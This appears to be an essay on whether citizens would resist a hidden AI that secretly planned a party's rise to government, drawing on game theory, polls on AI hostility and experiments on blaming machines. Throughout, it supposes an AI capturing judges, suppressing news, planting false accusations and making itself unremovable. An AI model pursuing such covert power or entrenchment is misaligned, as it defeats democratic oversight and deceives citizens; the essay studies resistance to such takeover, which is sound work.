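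The line is harder to draw in practice, because people would argue about how much advice from software amounts to control. A law passed beforehand could help, as the Declaration of Rights did, by defining what counts as control and what should happen in response.

People can also use moral judgement to settle on one equilibrium among several. The economist Roger Myerson argues that if people recognise justice as a way to identify the focal equilibrium, it can affect what even entirely selfish people do. A trade unionist who doesn't care who plans the budget might still expect everyone else to think it wrong for a machine to govern in secret. He can then expect them to act, so his r rises even though his principles haven't changed.

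All of this requires publicity. Michael Suk-Young Chwe's *Rational Ritual* (2001) studies how public events create common knowledge. One of its examples is the advertisement that introduced Apple's Macintosh during the 1984 Super Bowl. A computer is worth more to a buyer if other people buy the same kind. Viewers learned about the computer and, because everyone knew how many people watch the Super Bowl, also learned that a great many others had just heard about it. If the same number of people had seen the advertisement one at a time, each would have learned only that the computer existed. Chwe found that companies selling goods that are worth more when others buy them tend to pay more per viewer to advertise on popular programmes.

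Harbour's records could spread in either way. They might pass privately from friend to friend until 70 percent of adults have read them. Each reader believes that an AI ran the campaign, so q is 0.6, but thinks few others know, so r is perhaps 0.1. The saving, 6qr, is then 0.36, and nobody resists although most people know the truth. Then a presenter reads out the records on the main news. Most viewers learn nothing new about the AI, but they learn that their neighbours know. If r rises to 0.6, the saving rises to 2.16, and the same people resist although their fears haven't changed.

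So Harbour would only have to keep the secret off the main news, which the licensing law makes easier. A country where people get their news from many separate channels might have the same problem without any censorship, because no single broadcast would show Harbour voters what the other side had just seen.

### False accusations

Exposing the AI would do much less to unite people against it if politicians often accused each other of taking orders from an AI. They would have good reason to make the charge, because it is dramatic and hard to disprove, and even a rival who uses ordinary campaign software would look a little guilty.

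We can use Bayes' rule to estimate how much damage this would do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI directs 5 percent of governing parties and that 90 percent of these are publicly accused of it. If only 1 percent of the innocent parties are also accused, an accusation is correct about 83 percent of the time. A voter who puts her own risk at 0.6 under an AI and 0.2 under a human should then put it at about 0.53 when a party is accused. With r at 0.6, the saving from resistance is 1.91, so she resists.

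If rivals accuse three in ten innocent parties, an accusation is correct only about 14 percent of the time. Her risk is then about 0.25 and the saving is 0.92, so she sensibly stays at home. The records about Harbour might be just as genuine in both countries, but people in the second country have often heard such accusations made falsely.

I kept r fixed at 0.6 in both calculations, which makes the second country look better than it should. Even a voter convinced by the records would have to wonder whether Harbour's supporters had dismissed them as the usual smear, so r would fall along with q. A hidden AI could cause this on purpose, since inventing accusations against innocent parties takes little effort. False charges could also succeed, and a country that brought down an honest government over forged records would have made a serious mistake and would be slower to act the next time.

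An accusation is more credible when the accuser has more to lose by lying. An employee who hands over records under her own name, and may go to prison if she forged them, gives people better reason to believe her than a rival's press officer does. Courts and independent technical examiners could do more if both sides trusted them before the scandal began, but by then Harbour has chosen many of the judges.

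### A model of resistance to AI

MIT physicists Peter Park and Max Tegmark built a game to try to explain why artists and writers who were already losing income to AI got so little help from people whose jobs were still safe. In the game, described in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023), a "pro-human movement" wants to restrict AI to uses that help people in their work, and an "AI replacement movement" wants no such restrictions.

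Each movement has a total strength and is split into some number of parts. The two movements fight a series of battles along a line. The winner of each battle gains one step of ground, and the war ends when one movement has none left. A movement's chance of winning each battle depends on how large its parts are compared with the enemy's. Splitting into more parts therefore makes every battle harder to win, but it also gives the movement more ground to lose before it is beaten.

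Which effect is larger depends on the opponent's strength. I used Park and Tegmark's formulas to work an example with an opponent in two parts. If the opponent is half as strong as the movement, a united movement wins the war 76 percent of the time and a movement split in two wins 80 percent of the time. If the opponent is four times as strong, unity raises the movement's chance from about 6 percent to about 14 percent. Park and Tegmark prove in general that complete unity is best against a strong enough opponent. People who misjudge the opponent's strength may therefore choose the wrong way to organise.

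Park and Tegmark then ask whether members would choose to unite. Greater unity requires each member to give something up now and benefits them only if the movement wins, and any single member can veto it. The paper describes five kinds of member who would rather wait and see. Myopic members care little about the future. Naive members underestimate how much they would lose. Collaborationists expect to gain from the other side's victory. Defeatists think the movement will lose whatever they do, and complacent members think it is sure to win.

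Several of these voters correspond to terms in the formula. The naive voter has a low q, the collaborationist has a high s, and the defeatist doubts that resistance can work, which has much the same effect as a low r. The complacent voter is new, because in Weingast's game a group knows that the ruler survives unless it acts, whereas a Harbour voter might reasonably assume that the police or the next election will deal with the AI without her. So the publicity has to be alarming enough to make people act, but not so alarming that they give up. A newspaper report that the planner had already made itself impossible to remove could create millions of defeatists, whether or not it was true.

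Park and Tegmark also describe a case that fits Harbour's human proxies rather well. Benji Smith, a developer, fed some 25,000 books into Prosecraft, a site for analysing prose, and closed it after an outcry from their authors. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called him "a civilian casualty of the anti-AI crusade." The argument moved from what the software had done to how people had treated a sympathetic man. The nurse would attract much more sympathy than Smith did.

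The model has limits as a guide to the Harbour case. Its opponent is a movement of companies and their supporters whose aims are public, so there is no secret to discover. Unity is also harder in the model than in politics, because everyone must agree to it, whereas 60 percent of voters can remove a government over the objections of the rest. The evidence for the model is loose. Park and Tegmark match its predictions to remarks by industry leaders, to corporate campaigns, and to wars such as Napoleon's first Italian campaign, all of which they picked as illustrations, and they call the result preliminary corroboration. A fair test would also have to look for divided movements that won.

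### Where the numbers would have to come from

Weingast's game explains why a bribed group stays quiet, and the formula shows how much fear or trust would have to change for the group to act. But q, r and s are inputs to these models, so none of the models can establish their real values. Anyone who chooses 0.6 for an exposed AI is already assuming much of what they would need to prove to support the hopeful view.

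Experiments on how people blame machines, and on whether a machine opponent makes them side with other humans, bear on q and r. The history of outsiders who governed well bears on s. Measuring r is especially hard because r is what people expect of one another after an event that has not happened, and they may not know it themselves until they see who is in the street. The three numbers also differ between voters. A broadcaster who has lost his licence has little doubt about q, while a pensioner in one of the port towns may never have thought about it.

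Small errors in the inputs could change the result. In the table, people resist an exposed AI with good results because the saving is 2.16, just above the threshold of 2. If r were 0.55 instead of 0.6, the saving would be 1.98 and nobody would come out.

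## Opinion polls on hostility to AI

No pollster seems to have asked voters what they would do if an AI turned out to have planned the rise of a party they had voted for. Pollsters have asked Americans a great deal about AI in general, and in 2026 the answers are mostly hostile. These polls give some idea of how much danger voters see (q in the formula) and how much benefit they think they get (part of s). They reveal very little about r, because pollsters ask respondents about their own feelings and not about what they expect their neighbours to do.

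### Three polls from autumn 2026

The most recent national polls followed a summer of news about AI agents that had acted on their own. CBS News and the polling firm YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and even more worry that people will use the models to harm others. Americans would like AI to slow down, though very few want to stop it completely, and more want the government to restrict AI than to promote it. But most also think the United States must develop AI faster than China does. It would be hard to do both, and a government that had to choose could claim public support for either.

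The Associated Press and the research centre NORC polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. According to the AP's report, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64 percent think AI is developing too fast, 27 percent think the pace is about right and 8 percent think it is too slow. About eight in ten, including most Democrats and most Republicans, said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control.

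Of all the poll findings, this one comes closest to a principle that both sides might defend, but it is a weak test. About as many people wanted the government to make protecting workers a priority, and respondents could call every item on the list important. Few people will tell an interviewer that human control doesn't matter. The question also doesn't define "human control", so Harbour's defenders could give the same answer as their opponents, arguing that human ministers proposed the judges law and a human parliament passed it.

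ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos polled 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October. According to ABC's report, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, carried by the New Hampshire radio station The Pulse of NH, 57 percent called AI bad for society and 42 percent called it good. Respondents split almost evenly on whether AI was good or bad for them personally, with 50 percent answering good and 49 percent bad. Seventeen percent called AI "extremely" bad for society, compared with 2 percent who called it extremely good.

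The even split on personal effects in ABC's poll partly reflects the answers respondents could choose from. When Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters in April whether AI helps or hurts their own lives, 30 percent said it hurts, 26 percent said it helps and 43 percent said it makes no difference. In a February survey by the Pew Research Center (2026) about the next twenty years, 31 percent expected a negative effect on themselves and 23 percent a positive one, while nearly half expected equal amounts of both or were not sure. Many of ABC's respondents probably had no strong view of how AI was affecting them and picked a side because they had to.

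In ABC's poll, 73 percent of respondents also saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65 percent that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62 percent that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without it. One third saw a high risk of human extinction. None of these risks quite matches the Harbour case, though the item about decisions comes closest. That item concerns people who rely too much on a chatbot, whereas Harbour voters could still make their own decisions even if an AI ran their country.

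### Whether hostility is growing

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults, reports that the share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026. The share expecting more good fell only from 38 to 34 percent, while the share with no opinion fell by 7 points. The biggest change may therefore have been that undecided people made up their minds.

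Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), published in July with Bentley University, reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. In 2026, 52 percent chose the option that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. Young adults account for much of the recent change. Among people aged 18 to 29, the share who see more harm rose from 27 percent in 2024 to 47 percent in 2026.

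The Pew Research Center's polls are the longest-running series and have recently been the steadiest. In June 2026, 52 percent of 3,488 adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021 (Pew Research Center, 2026). *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data* (Alberto, 2026), a compilation of polls, lists Pew's 2025 figure as 50 percent.

In July 2023, 72 percent of voters polled already preferred to slow AI development and 8 percent wanted to speed it up, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). YouGov ran the poll for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution. Three in four Democrats and the same share of Republicans thought AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. The ABC figure of one third is much lower, but "could eventually" is easier to agree with than "high risk".

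Wording has just as large an effect within a single month. YouGov (2026) reports a poll of 9 to 11 May 2026 in which 71 percent thought AI was moving too fast. Alberto lists a poll for *Politico*, published the same month, in which 44 percent thought it was developing too quickly. This 27-point gap between pollsters is bigger than nearly every trend in these series, so the trends are meaningful only when the same pollster repeats the same question.

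### Where the parties agree and where they split

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from President Trump's tax bill. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025), in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, compare the vote with their own April survey, in which 60 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans thought AI would threaten the future of humanity. RCR Wireless News' *UMD survey finds bipartisan support for AI regulation* (2025) describes a University of Maryland poll of 1,202 adults in which more than 80 percent of each party supported government certification of AI systems.

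Other questions divide the parties much more. The table lists eight of them in order of the gap.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government should certify AI systems (2025) | 81% | 84% | −3 | RCR Wireless News |
| Unwilling to work under an AI supervisor (March 2026) | 84% | 78% | 6 | Quinnipiac University |
| High risk of people losing the ability to decide without AI (October 2026) | 68% | 55% | 13 | The Pulse of NH |
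| AI is bad for society (October 2026) | 63% | 47% | 16 | The Pulse of NH |
| High risk of human extinction (October 2026) | 40% | 24% | 16 | The Pulse of NH |
| Very concerned about AI (March 2026) | 49% | 28% | 21 | Quinnipiac University |
| Opposed to a data centre in their community (October 2026) | 81% | 58% | 23 | The Pulse of NH |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI (October 2026) | 80% | 54% | 26 | The Pulse of NH |

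Democrats and Republicans differ least on whether the state should check AI systems and whether a machine should give a person orders at work. They differ most on whether the government is doing enough, which partly reflects opinions of a Republican president. They also differ in how many are "very concerned." When people who are "somewhat concerned" are included, 89 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans are concerned, but these totals are a poor guide to how many would act, because people who are only somewhat concerned don't usually go on strike.

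*Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), a Pew passage republished by prorevnews, reports that Republicans had been more likely than Democrats to feel concerned since 2021, until the two drew level in a June survey, apparently that of 2025. By 2026 Democrats were the more hostile party on most questions. One explanation is that people worry less about AI when their own side is in charge of it. Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax and has resisted slowing it down. In the ABC poll, 80 percent of Republicans who identify with his MAGA movement approved of how he handles AI, against 49 percent of other Republicans. The polls can't show that his position changed anyone's mind, since voters who already liked AI may also be the ones who like him. If he did change minds, though, a Harbour leader who stood by the planner might persuade many of his voters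 to do the same.

In the ABC poll, 49 percent of Americans trusted neither party to handle AI, a similar share to April's. In the AP poll, the share was about four in ten. Even among people who identify with a party, roughly three in ten told the AP that neither party was better equipped. This distrust partly supports the hopeful view, because a Harbour voter could turn against the planner without feeling that she had joined the opposition. But it also means that nobody has the standing to lead. In the chain from exposure to resistance, the distrust would help people reach a shared judgement but make it harder for them to act together.

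### Would people accept an AI in place of politicians?

In 2019 researchers at IE University in Spain surveyed 2,500 people across several European countries, and a quarter said they would prefer an AI to politicians for policy decisions (Bischof, 2019). This was years before most people had used a chatbot, so respondents were probably comparing politicians they knew with an AI they had to imagine.

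A more recent American survey, by Rasmussen Reports (2025), produced a higher figure among younger people. It asked likely voters aged 18 to 39 whether, if AI kept improving, they would support a proposal to "take power away from most human lawmakers" and let an advanced AI control the majority of public policy decisions. Twenty percent strongly supported this, 21 percent somewhat supported it, 15 percent somewhat opposed it, and 34 percent strongly opposed it.

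Before asking the question, the interviewers told people that many Americans were unhappy with how effective officials and politicians were, which invites complaints about politicians. The Heartland Institute, a conservative think tank that helped run the survey, presented the result as a danger. Its spokesman Donald Kendal describes an emerging "AI strong man mentality" in 98.3 FM The Word's *Four in Ten Young Adults Open to AI-Controlled Government, Survey Finds*. The article reports 55 percent support among the conservatives in the sample.

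People answer very differently when asked about particular decisions. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one American in ten would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision, on matters such as hiring, loans or parole. In the Quinnipiac poll, 80 percent would refuse a job in which an AI program assigned their tasks and set their schedule. Even if an AI had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, only 3 percent would rely on the AI alone, while 81 percent would want both the AI and a human. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* reports that people surveyed in Britain and Japan accept members of parliament using AI as a tool but are deeply resistant to handing it democratic decisions.

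The high and low figures may be consistent. A voter who is fed up with lawmakers can like the idea of replacing them with AI and still want a person to decide whether her brother gets parole. She would probably also imagine that someone could switch the AI off. The medical answer is the most useful for Harbour because most people want a human involved even when they assume that the AI does better. But they want the AI involved too, and Harbour's ministers could say that their government involves both.

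The survey by Rasmussen and Heartland also differs from the Harbour case in that it describes a public proposal, which voters could debate and reject, whereas Harbour's planner got its power in secret. Someone who would vote for the proposal might be furious about the secrecy, so the 41 percent would not necessarily defend an exposed AI. But their support makes it harder to claim that nearly everyone regards rule by AI as unthinkable.

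Polls from outside the United States otherwise deal mostly with regulation. In a 17-country study published by the accounting firm KPMG in early 2023, 71 percent thought AI regulation necessary. According to Axios, confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI ranged from 86 percent in China and 70 percent in India to 49 percent in the United States and 45 percent in Britain. In a country with high confidence, people who learned of a hidden AI might wait for the government to deal with it, which would not help if the AI had captured the government.

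### A reserve of hostility, or a mild dislike

Many people who are hostile to AI are hostile to its owners. In a CBS News (2026) poll in May, 78 percent agreed that AI companies were encouraging AI's use to give themselves more power. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 47 percent of Americans think the people leading AI's development do not represent their interests, up from 37 percent a year earlier, while 5 percent think they do. Part of this hostility would disappear if a public university had built Harbour's planner.

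Data centres are unpopular for reasons that have even less to do with who governs. Quinnipiac gave opponents of a local data centre three possible reasons, and 72 percent picked electricity costs, 64 percent water use and 41 percent noise. Harbour lowered electricity bills, so a voter whose complaint about AI is her power bill might find that the system she has just read about has addressed it.

None of these polls includes a human comparison, so they don't measure the identity effect. Eight in ten respondents want AI under human control, but a similar share might well want the government free of control by billionaires or foreign states. The people who want AI under human control could also have voted for Harbour regardless.

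The polls better support the view that hostility to AI is mild. YouGov (2026) let people choose any words that described their feelings about advances in AI, and their choices included "cautious" (54 percent), "concerned" (47 percent) and "skeptical" (38 percent). Voters who described AI in their own words were calmer. In Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (June 2026), 14 percent described AI as innovative or helpful, 14 percent as a bad idea, and 10 percent as frightening or dangerous, down from 16 percent in 2023. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, reports that voters asked to choose between two worries lean towards economic disruption over AI falling out of human control.

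People also keep using AI despite distrusting it. In the Quinnipiac polls, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37 to 51 percent in the same year that expectations of harm rose by 11 points. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in early 2026, 23 percent of heavy users expected AI's effect to be positive and 34 percent negative, compared with 11 and 46 percent of non-users. Using AI may make people less negative, or people who dislike AI may avoid it. Even heavy users lean negative, though, so regular use doesn't seem to turn people into supporters. Using AI themselves may make people less shocked that a government used it too.

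*How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026), by the survey company Verasight, came closest to asking about an exposure. Of 1,000 adults, 44.7 percent said they would be less likely to support a candidate on learning that the campaign had used AI for things like websites, advertisements and canvassing scripts, including 23.8 percent who would be much less likely. If Harbour had won 45 percent of the vote and then lost 23.8 percent of its supporters, it would fall to about 34 percent. It could easily lose the next election, but it would still have a third of voters on its side. The true loss might be larger, since an AI that plans a government is worse than one that writes leaflets. It might also be smaller, because people answering about an unnamed candidate give up nothing, while a Harbour voter would be giving up the nurse.

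Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the AP that he expected to see self-driving trucks on his motorway day and night. He mentioned *The Terminator*, a film in which machines kill people, but added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." His q might be quite high, but he sounds like the defeatist in Park and Tegmark's model. An organiser who saw him counted as hostile to AI in a poll would learn little about whether he would take part.

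The best evidence of latent hostility to AI is how quickly opinion turned against data centres once they became a concrete issue in people's own towns. Alberto cites polls by Change Research in which support for building them locally fell from 51 percent in March 2025 to about 25 percent in April 2026, while opposition rose from 26 to 65 percent. Exposing an AI planner would also turn a vague worry into something specific. But voters give up almost nothing by opposing a building, and the change in opinion differed by party. In Marquette Law School's polls of Wisconsin voters, which Alberto also cites, the share who thought the costs of large data centres outweighed the benefits rose between October 2025 and February 2026 from 56 to 85 percent among Democrats and from 55 to 76 percent among independents. Among Republicans, whose president champions data centres, it went from 53 to 55 percent.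 If an exposed AI had a similar effect, most of the new anger would come from people who had never voted for Harbour.

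## Experiments on blame and human solidarity when a machine is the actor

Experiments can supply the human comparison that the polls lack by telling some people a story about a machine and others the same story about a person. Reminding people of robots seems to make them feel closer to other humans, which would help a country unite against Harbour's planner. But people are less outraged by the same wrong when an algorithm commits it, which would make uniting harder. The psychologist Kurt Gray co-authored the research behind both findings.

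### Robots and human solidarity

A Christian and a Muslim may seem more alike when compared with a robot, because both are human. Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) tested this in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, which reports six studies with 3,312 people. They expected reminders of robot workers to increase panhumanism, a sense of belonging to one human group that overrides national, racial or religious divisions, and so to reduce prejudice.

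In one study, 323 people read a newspaper-style article arguing either that robots were taking more and more jobs or that this was largely a myth. They then said which of four groups they would refuse to live near: immigrants, gay people, people of another race, and people of another religion. Those who read that robots were taking jobs named 0.38 groups on average, and the others named 0.59.

A study closer to politics asked 599 people how they would feel about members of similar outsider groups in five roles, including politician and military commander. Participants who also rated "an advanced humanoid robot" in each role scored the human outsiders 7.7 points higher on a 100-point scale than the other participants did. This may only reflect how people use a scale, since someone who has just considered a robot as a son-in-law can rate an immigrant higher in that role without feeling any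 closer to immigrants.

The bonus study is harder to explain that way. Jackson and colleagues asked 729 people to imagine being the treasurer of a future community and to divide $3,000 among thirty workers. When all the workers were human, Black workers received $4.67 less on average than white workers. When the community also included robots, the gap was $1.29, too small to distinguish from zero. But the money was imaginary, and even the larger gap was under 5 percent of an equal share.

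The remaining experiments measured panhumanism directly. In one, 583 people wrote a few sentences about the growing robot workforce, a time they had felt anxious, or their breakfast, and then sorted groups of people into two boxes, one containing themselves. Those who wrote about robots put one more group in their own box but were no less prejudiced than the others on any of the three measures. The team suspects the absorbing sorting task weakened the effect. In the last study, of 607 people, reminders of robots raised both panhumanism and ratings of outsiders. However, the instructions asked participants to consider how they might feel about other humans as robots became more common, which comes close to telling them the expected answer.

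The team's own pooled estimate across the studies is a d of 0.26, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. At that size, an average person reminded of robots would be more tolerant than about 60 percent of people who had not been reminded, compared with 50 percent if the reminder had no effect. The estimate was similar across income and political groups.

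The main gap in this evidence for Harbour's country is that the experiments measured prejudice about race, religion, sexuality and immigration, while the country is divided by party. The sorting task did include left-wing and right-wing extremists, but the researchers counted only how many groups people accepted, so the results don't show whether participants moved closer to their political enemies. Solidarity alone would not start a strike either, because the formula requires voters to expect some harm.

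Jackson and colleagues also report contrary evidence. Across 37 countries over 42 years, those that automated fastest had larger increases in open prejudice towards outsiders, partly because unemployment rose. They cite other studies, including one of the 2016 American presidential election and one of radical-right voters, as evidence that the threat of automation can make people feel less secure and more hostile to immigrants.

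They suggest that both results could be true. People who picture robots as a rival group may feel closer to other humans, while people who see automation as an economic change, such as self-checkout tills, may see other humans as competitors for the remaining jobs. People who don't know that machines are taking their jobs may blame immigrants instead. Voters would at least know from Harbour's exposure that a machine was responsible. But they would see several thousand pages of planning records rather than a humanoid robot, and many might picture the planner as office software.

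### The algorithmic outrage deficit

In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues tested whether people get less angry about a wrong when a machine is responsible. They based their main story on a real case: Amazon built a program to screen job applicants and found that it marked women down. In the story, a software company hires almost no women because they get lower ratings in the first screening. Some participants read that a human resources specialist did the screening, and others read that a self-learning algorithm did.

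Among 770 participants, average outrage on a 100-point scale was 73 for the specialist and 61 for the algorithm (d = 0.42). The researchers call this gap the algorithmic outrage deficit. They tested the explanation that people are angry about motives as well as harm, and think a machine is less likely to have a hateful motive. Participants rated the specialist's prejudice at 75 and the algorithm's at 59. After the researchers adjusted for that difference, the gap in outrage disappeared.

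The team added participants to this study after the first 240 gave an unclear result, a practice that can make a chance finding look real. But they registered the extension in advance and found the deficit again in five further experiments covering race, age and sex discrimination. The largest, with 1,503 people chosen to resemble the British population, found an effect size (d) of 0.26, and the smallest, with 122 people, found 0.80. Small samples tend to exaggerate effects, so the true figure is probably closer to 0.26.

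In that British sample, men were also clearly less outraged when an algorithm, rather than a person, discriminated against women. Women's outrage fell much less, and the drop was only marginally significant. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. If it holds, the outrage deficit is strongest among bystanders, whose help the victims need in Weingast's game.

Knowing more about AI didn't help. Among 155 technology workers in Norway, those who considered themselves more knowledgeable about AI showed a larger deficit.

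Bigman and colleagues warn that a smaller outcry could weaken collective action against discrimination, leaving injustice "unnoticed and unopposed" when an algorithm commits it. In another of their studies, 225 men judged whether a company was legally liable for intentional discrimination. Their average score was 67 out of 100 when a person had done the screening and 49 when an algorithm had.

### Objecting to the machine and objecting to the harm

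The outrage deficit concerns what the machine does, but people may also object to the machine having the job at all. One of Bigman and colleagues' studies measured both reactions. Its 458 participants rated their outrage at the company after learning who screened applications, and again after learning about the discrimination.

| Outrage at the company (0 to 100) | Algorithm | Human | Difference |
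|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning of the discrimination | 23.6 | 11.4 | +12.2 |
| Increase after learning of it | 40.9 | 48.7 | −7.8 |
| Final level | 64.5 | 60.2 | +4.3 |

The final difference of 4.3 points was not statistically significant. The identity effect in this study was close to zero because participants' objection to the machine's role offset their milder reaction to its conduct.

In Harbour's case, the objection to the machine's role could be much stronger than the reaction to its conduct. Directing a government is a much bigger task than screening job applications, so the objection to the role should be larger. The milder reaction to a machine's conduct would apply to the judges law and the broadcasting licences, which nobody was very angry about to begin with. If so, opponents who wanted a united response would do better to talk about the machine's position than about the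 laws. This is only an extrapolation from a study about hiring.

People also give machines less credit. In a study with 211 participants, a company that hired unusually many women scored 51 out of 100 for positive evaluation when a human specialist was responsible and 42 when an algorithm was. Learning that an AI had planned the hospital reforms might therefore make a Harbour voter less grateful, though she might still want to keep the queues short.

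### If the machine seems to want something

People are milder towards algorithms than towards humans because they see less malice in them. An AI caught trying to make itself impossible to remove would seem to have a motive, so it is reasonable to infer that this gap would shrink and might even reverse. None of these experiments tested a machine that seeks power, but some varied how intentional a machine's actions seemed.

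Bigman and colleagues gave each of 783 people one of four versions of the hiring story. Outrage, on a scale of 1 to 7, averaged 5.85 when a man discriminated and 5.52 when an algorithm did. When participants learned that the algorithm came from a firm notorious for mistreating women, outrage was 5.83, about the same as for the man. When it came from a firm founded by women that paid both sexes equally, outrage fell to 4.96. So this gap can disappear when people see prejudice behind the machine, although in this case the prejudice was its programmers'.

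Describing the machine as having desires of its own did not increase outrage. In a study of 737 people, some read that the algorithm developed tastes and preferences like a human on a hiring committee, and others read that it was a tool for computing scores. Those who read the humanlike description rated its prejudice 13 points higher out of 100, but outrage was 52 in both groups. Bigman and colleagues think a humanlike description also makes people more trusting and forgiving, which cancels the extra anger.

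This is a problem for the hopeful view. Opponents would want to describe Harbour's planner as a schemer that hungers for power, but that description also makes it seem more like a person, which can make some people like it. The humanlike algorithm in the study was only mildly humanlike, though, with a score of 40 out of 100, and it had no plans beyond choosing applicants. An AI that wanted to rule might frighten people more than one that chose engineers badly.

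In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), participants read about an assistant who deliberately installed malicious software on company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind. Colleagues lost work and managers scolded them. In the first study, of 720 people, participants judged a chatbot more harshly than a human assistant who had done the same. In the second, of 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal and described simply as an AI or a human, and participants judged the AI less harshly. The direction of the difference between judgments of the AI and the human thus changed with fairly small changes to the story.

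*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports a smaller experiment about an AI and its user who had both contributed to a bad outcome. Participants judged the AI more severely on every measure, including blame. They rated it as better able to foresee the outcome (68 against 38 on average). Of their explanations, 26 percent mentioned intent or foreseeability and 20 percent mentioned the AI's autonomy. There were only about fifty participants, but their reasons fit the idea that people judge a machine more harshly when it seems to know what it is doing.

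### Where the blame goes

People who feel that a machine can't deserve punishment may look for someone who can. Manoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer in which 513 people judged risky decisions by a person, a corporation or an AI. When harm followed, people blamed the AI least, and Stuart and Kneer suggest that participants were looking for a human to hold responsible. Similarly, *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reports that discrimination by an AI system increased blame for its developer and user, but people did not clearly condemn the system itself.

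Other studies find the reverse. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, reviews an experiment based on publicised AI failures in which people attributed more wrongness to the AI, but not to the organisation, programmers or users behind it. It also describes driving experiments with conflicting results on whether people blame automated drivers more or less than human ones. Blame seems to depend a lot on the story, and on whether it includes a human who obviously should have prevented the harm.

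In Harbour's case there are several such humans, and voters could direct their anger at any of them. If they blame the company that built the system, they may want it fined, and the party can present itself as another victim. If they blame the party's leaders, the AI becomes a detail in an ordinary scandal about dishonest politicians. They may also blame the nurse, because she is the closest human to the AI. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash, because people put too much responsibility on the nearest human operator. Blaming the nurse would please Harbour's opponents and drive its voters back to her side.

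People also extend blame from one machine to others more readily than from one person to others. Manoli and colleagues' participants thought worse of AIs in general after reading about Ezal if Ezal was an AI, but no worse of humans in general if Ezal was a human. The researchers suggest that people see AIs as an outgroup whose members are all alike. They cite work on welfare programmes in which an AI's mistake lowered people's opinion of other AIs more than a person's mistake lowered their opinion of other people.

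This habit would make it easier for voters to agree on a simple rule such as "no AI may run the government", because they would not wait to find out whether other systems were safer. It would also make them suspicious of every party that uses software, and Harbour's spokesman would ask which programs his opponents had used to write their leaflets.

### Losing a job to a robot

If an AI runs the government, it has in a sense taken politicians' jobs, and psychologists have studied how people feel about losing work to machines. Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019), in *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, found that people prefer workers to be replaced by other humans rather than robots, but that this preference reverses when the job is their own. When participants in the early studies imagined watching a company replace its staff, 67 percent preferred human replacements,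 but only 40 percent did when they imagined being one of the staff (Reynolds, 2019, *People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers*).

People minded being replaced by a robot less than being replaced by another person because it hurt their pride less. They compare themselves with other people more than with machines, so only a human successor implies that they were not good enough. Granulo and colleagues also found that people saw robots as the greater threat to their long-term economic future.

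This finding weakens one reason for expecting a strong reaction. I suggested a negative s for a voter who finds it degrading to take orders from a machine. Some voters would feel that way, but others might find it less humiliating to be outwitted by an AI than by a rival politician. The long-term fear works in the opposite direction, since it concerns the future and would raise q.

Most of Harbour's voters would be watching politicians lose power, not losing their own jobs, which puts them with the 67 percent who would rather see a human take over. The initial outrage at the company that let an algorithm screen applicants also came from people who were not personally affected but objected to a machine taking over a human role.

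Trade unions are among the organisations most able to call a general strike, so their reaction matters. In the Technical University of Munich's *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019), Christoph Fuchs, one of the researchers, says employee representatives may respond more weakly to job losses from automation than to those from, for example, outsourcing. He raised this as a possibility for future research, and the studies did not test it.

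### Labels on political messages

Labelling a message as AI-written is a small-scale version of revealing that an AI is behind a political movement. If people discounted an argument because a machine wrote it, they might also discount a party because a machine planned it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it.

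The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. People who saw the AI label moved about one point less than people who saw the human label, a difference that could easily be chance. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6 percent believed it. Party made no difference to the result, but older people who saw the AI label moved about three points less than older people who saw the human one.

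The researchers chose subjects on which few people had firm opinions, and they suggest that evidence and logic may persuade people regardless of who supplies them. Harbour's hospital queues might persuade voters in the same way, because people can see that the queues are shorter without trusting the planner.

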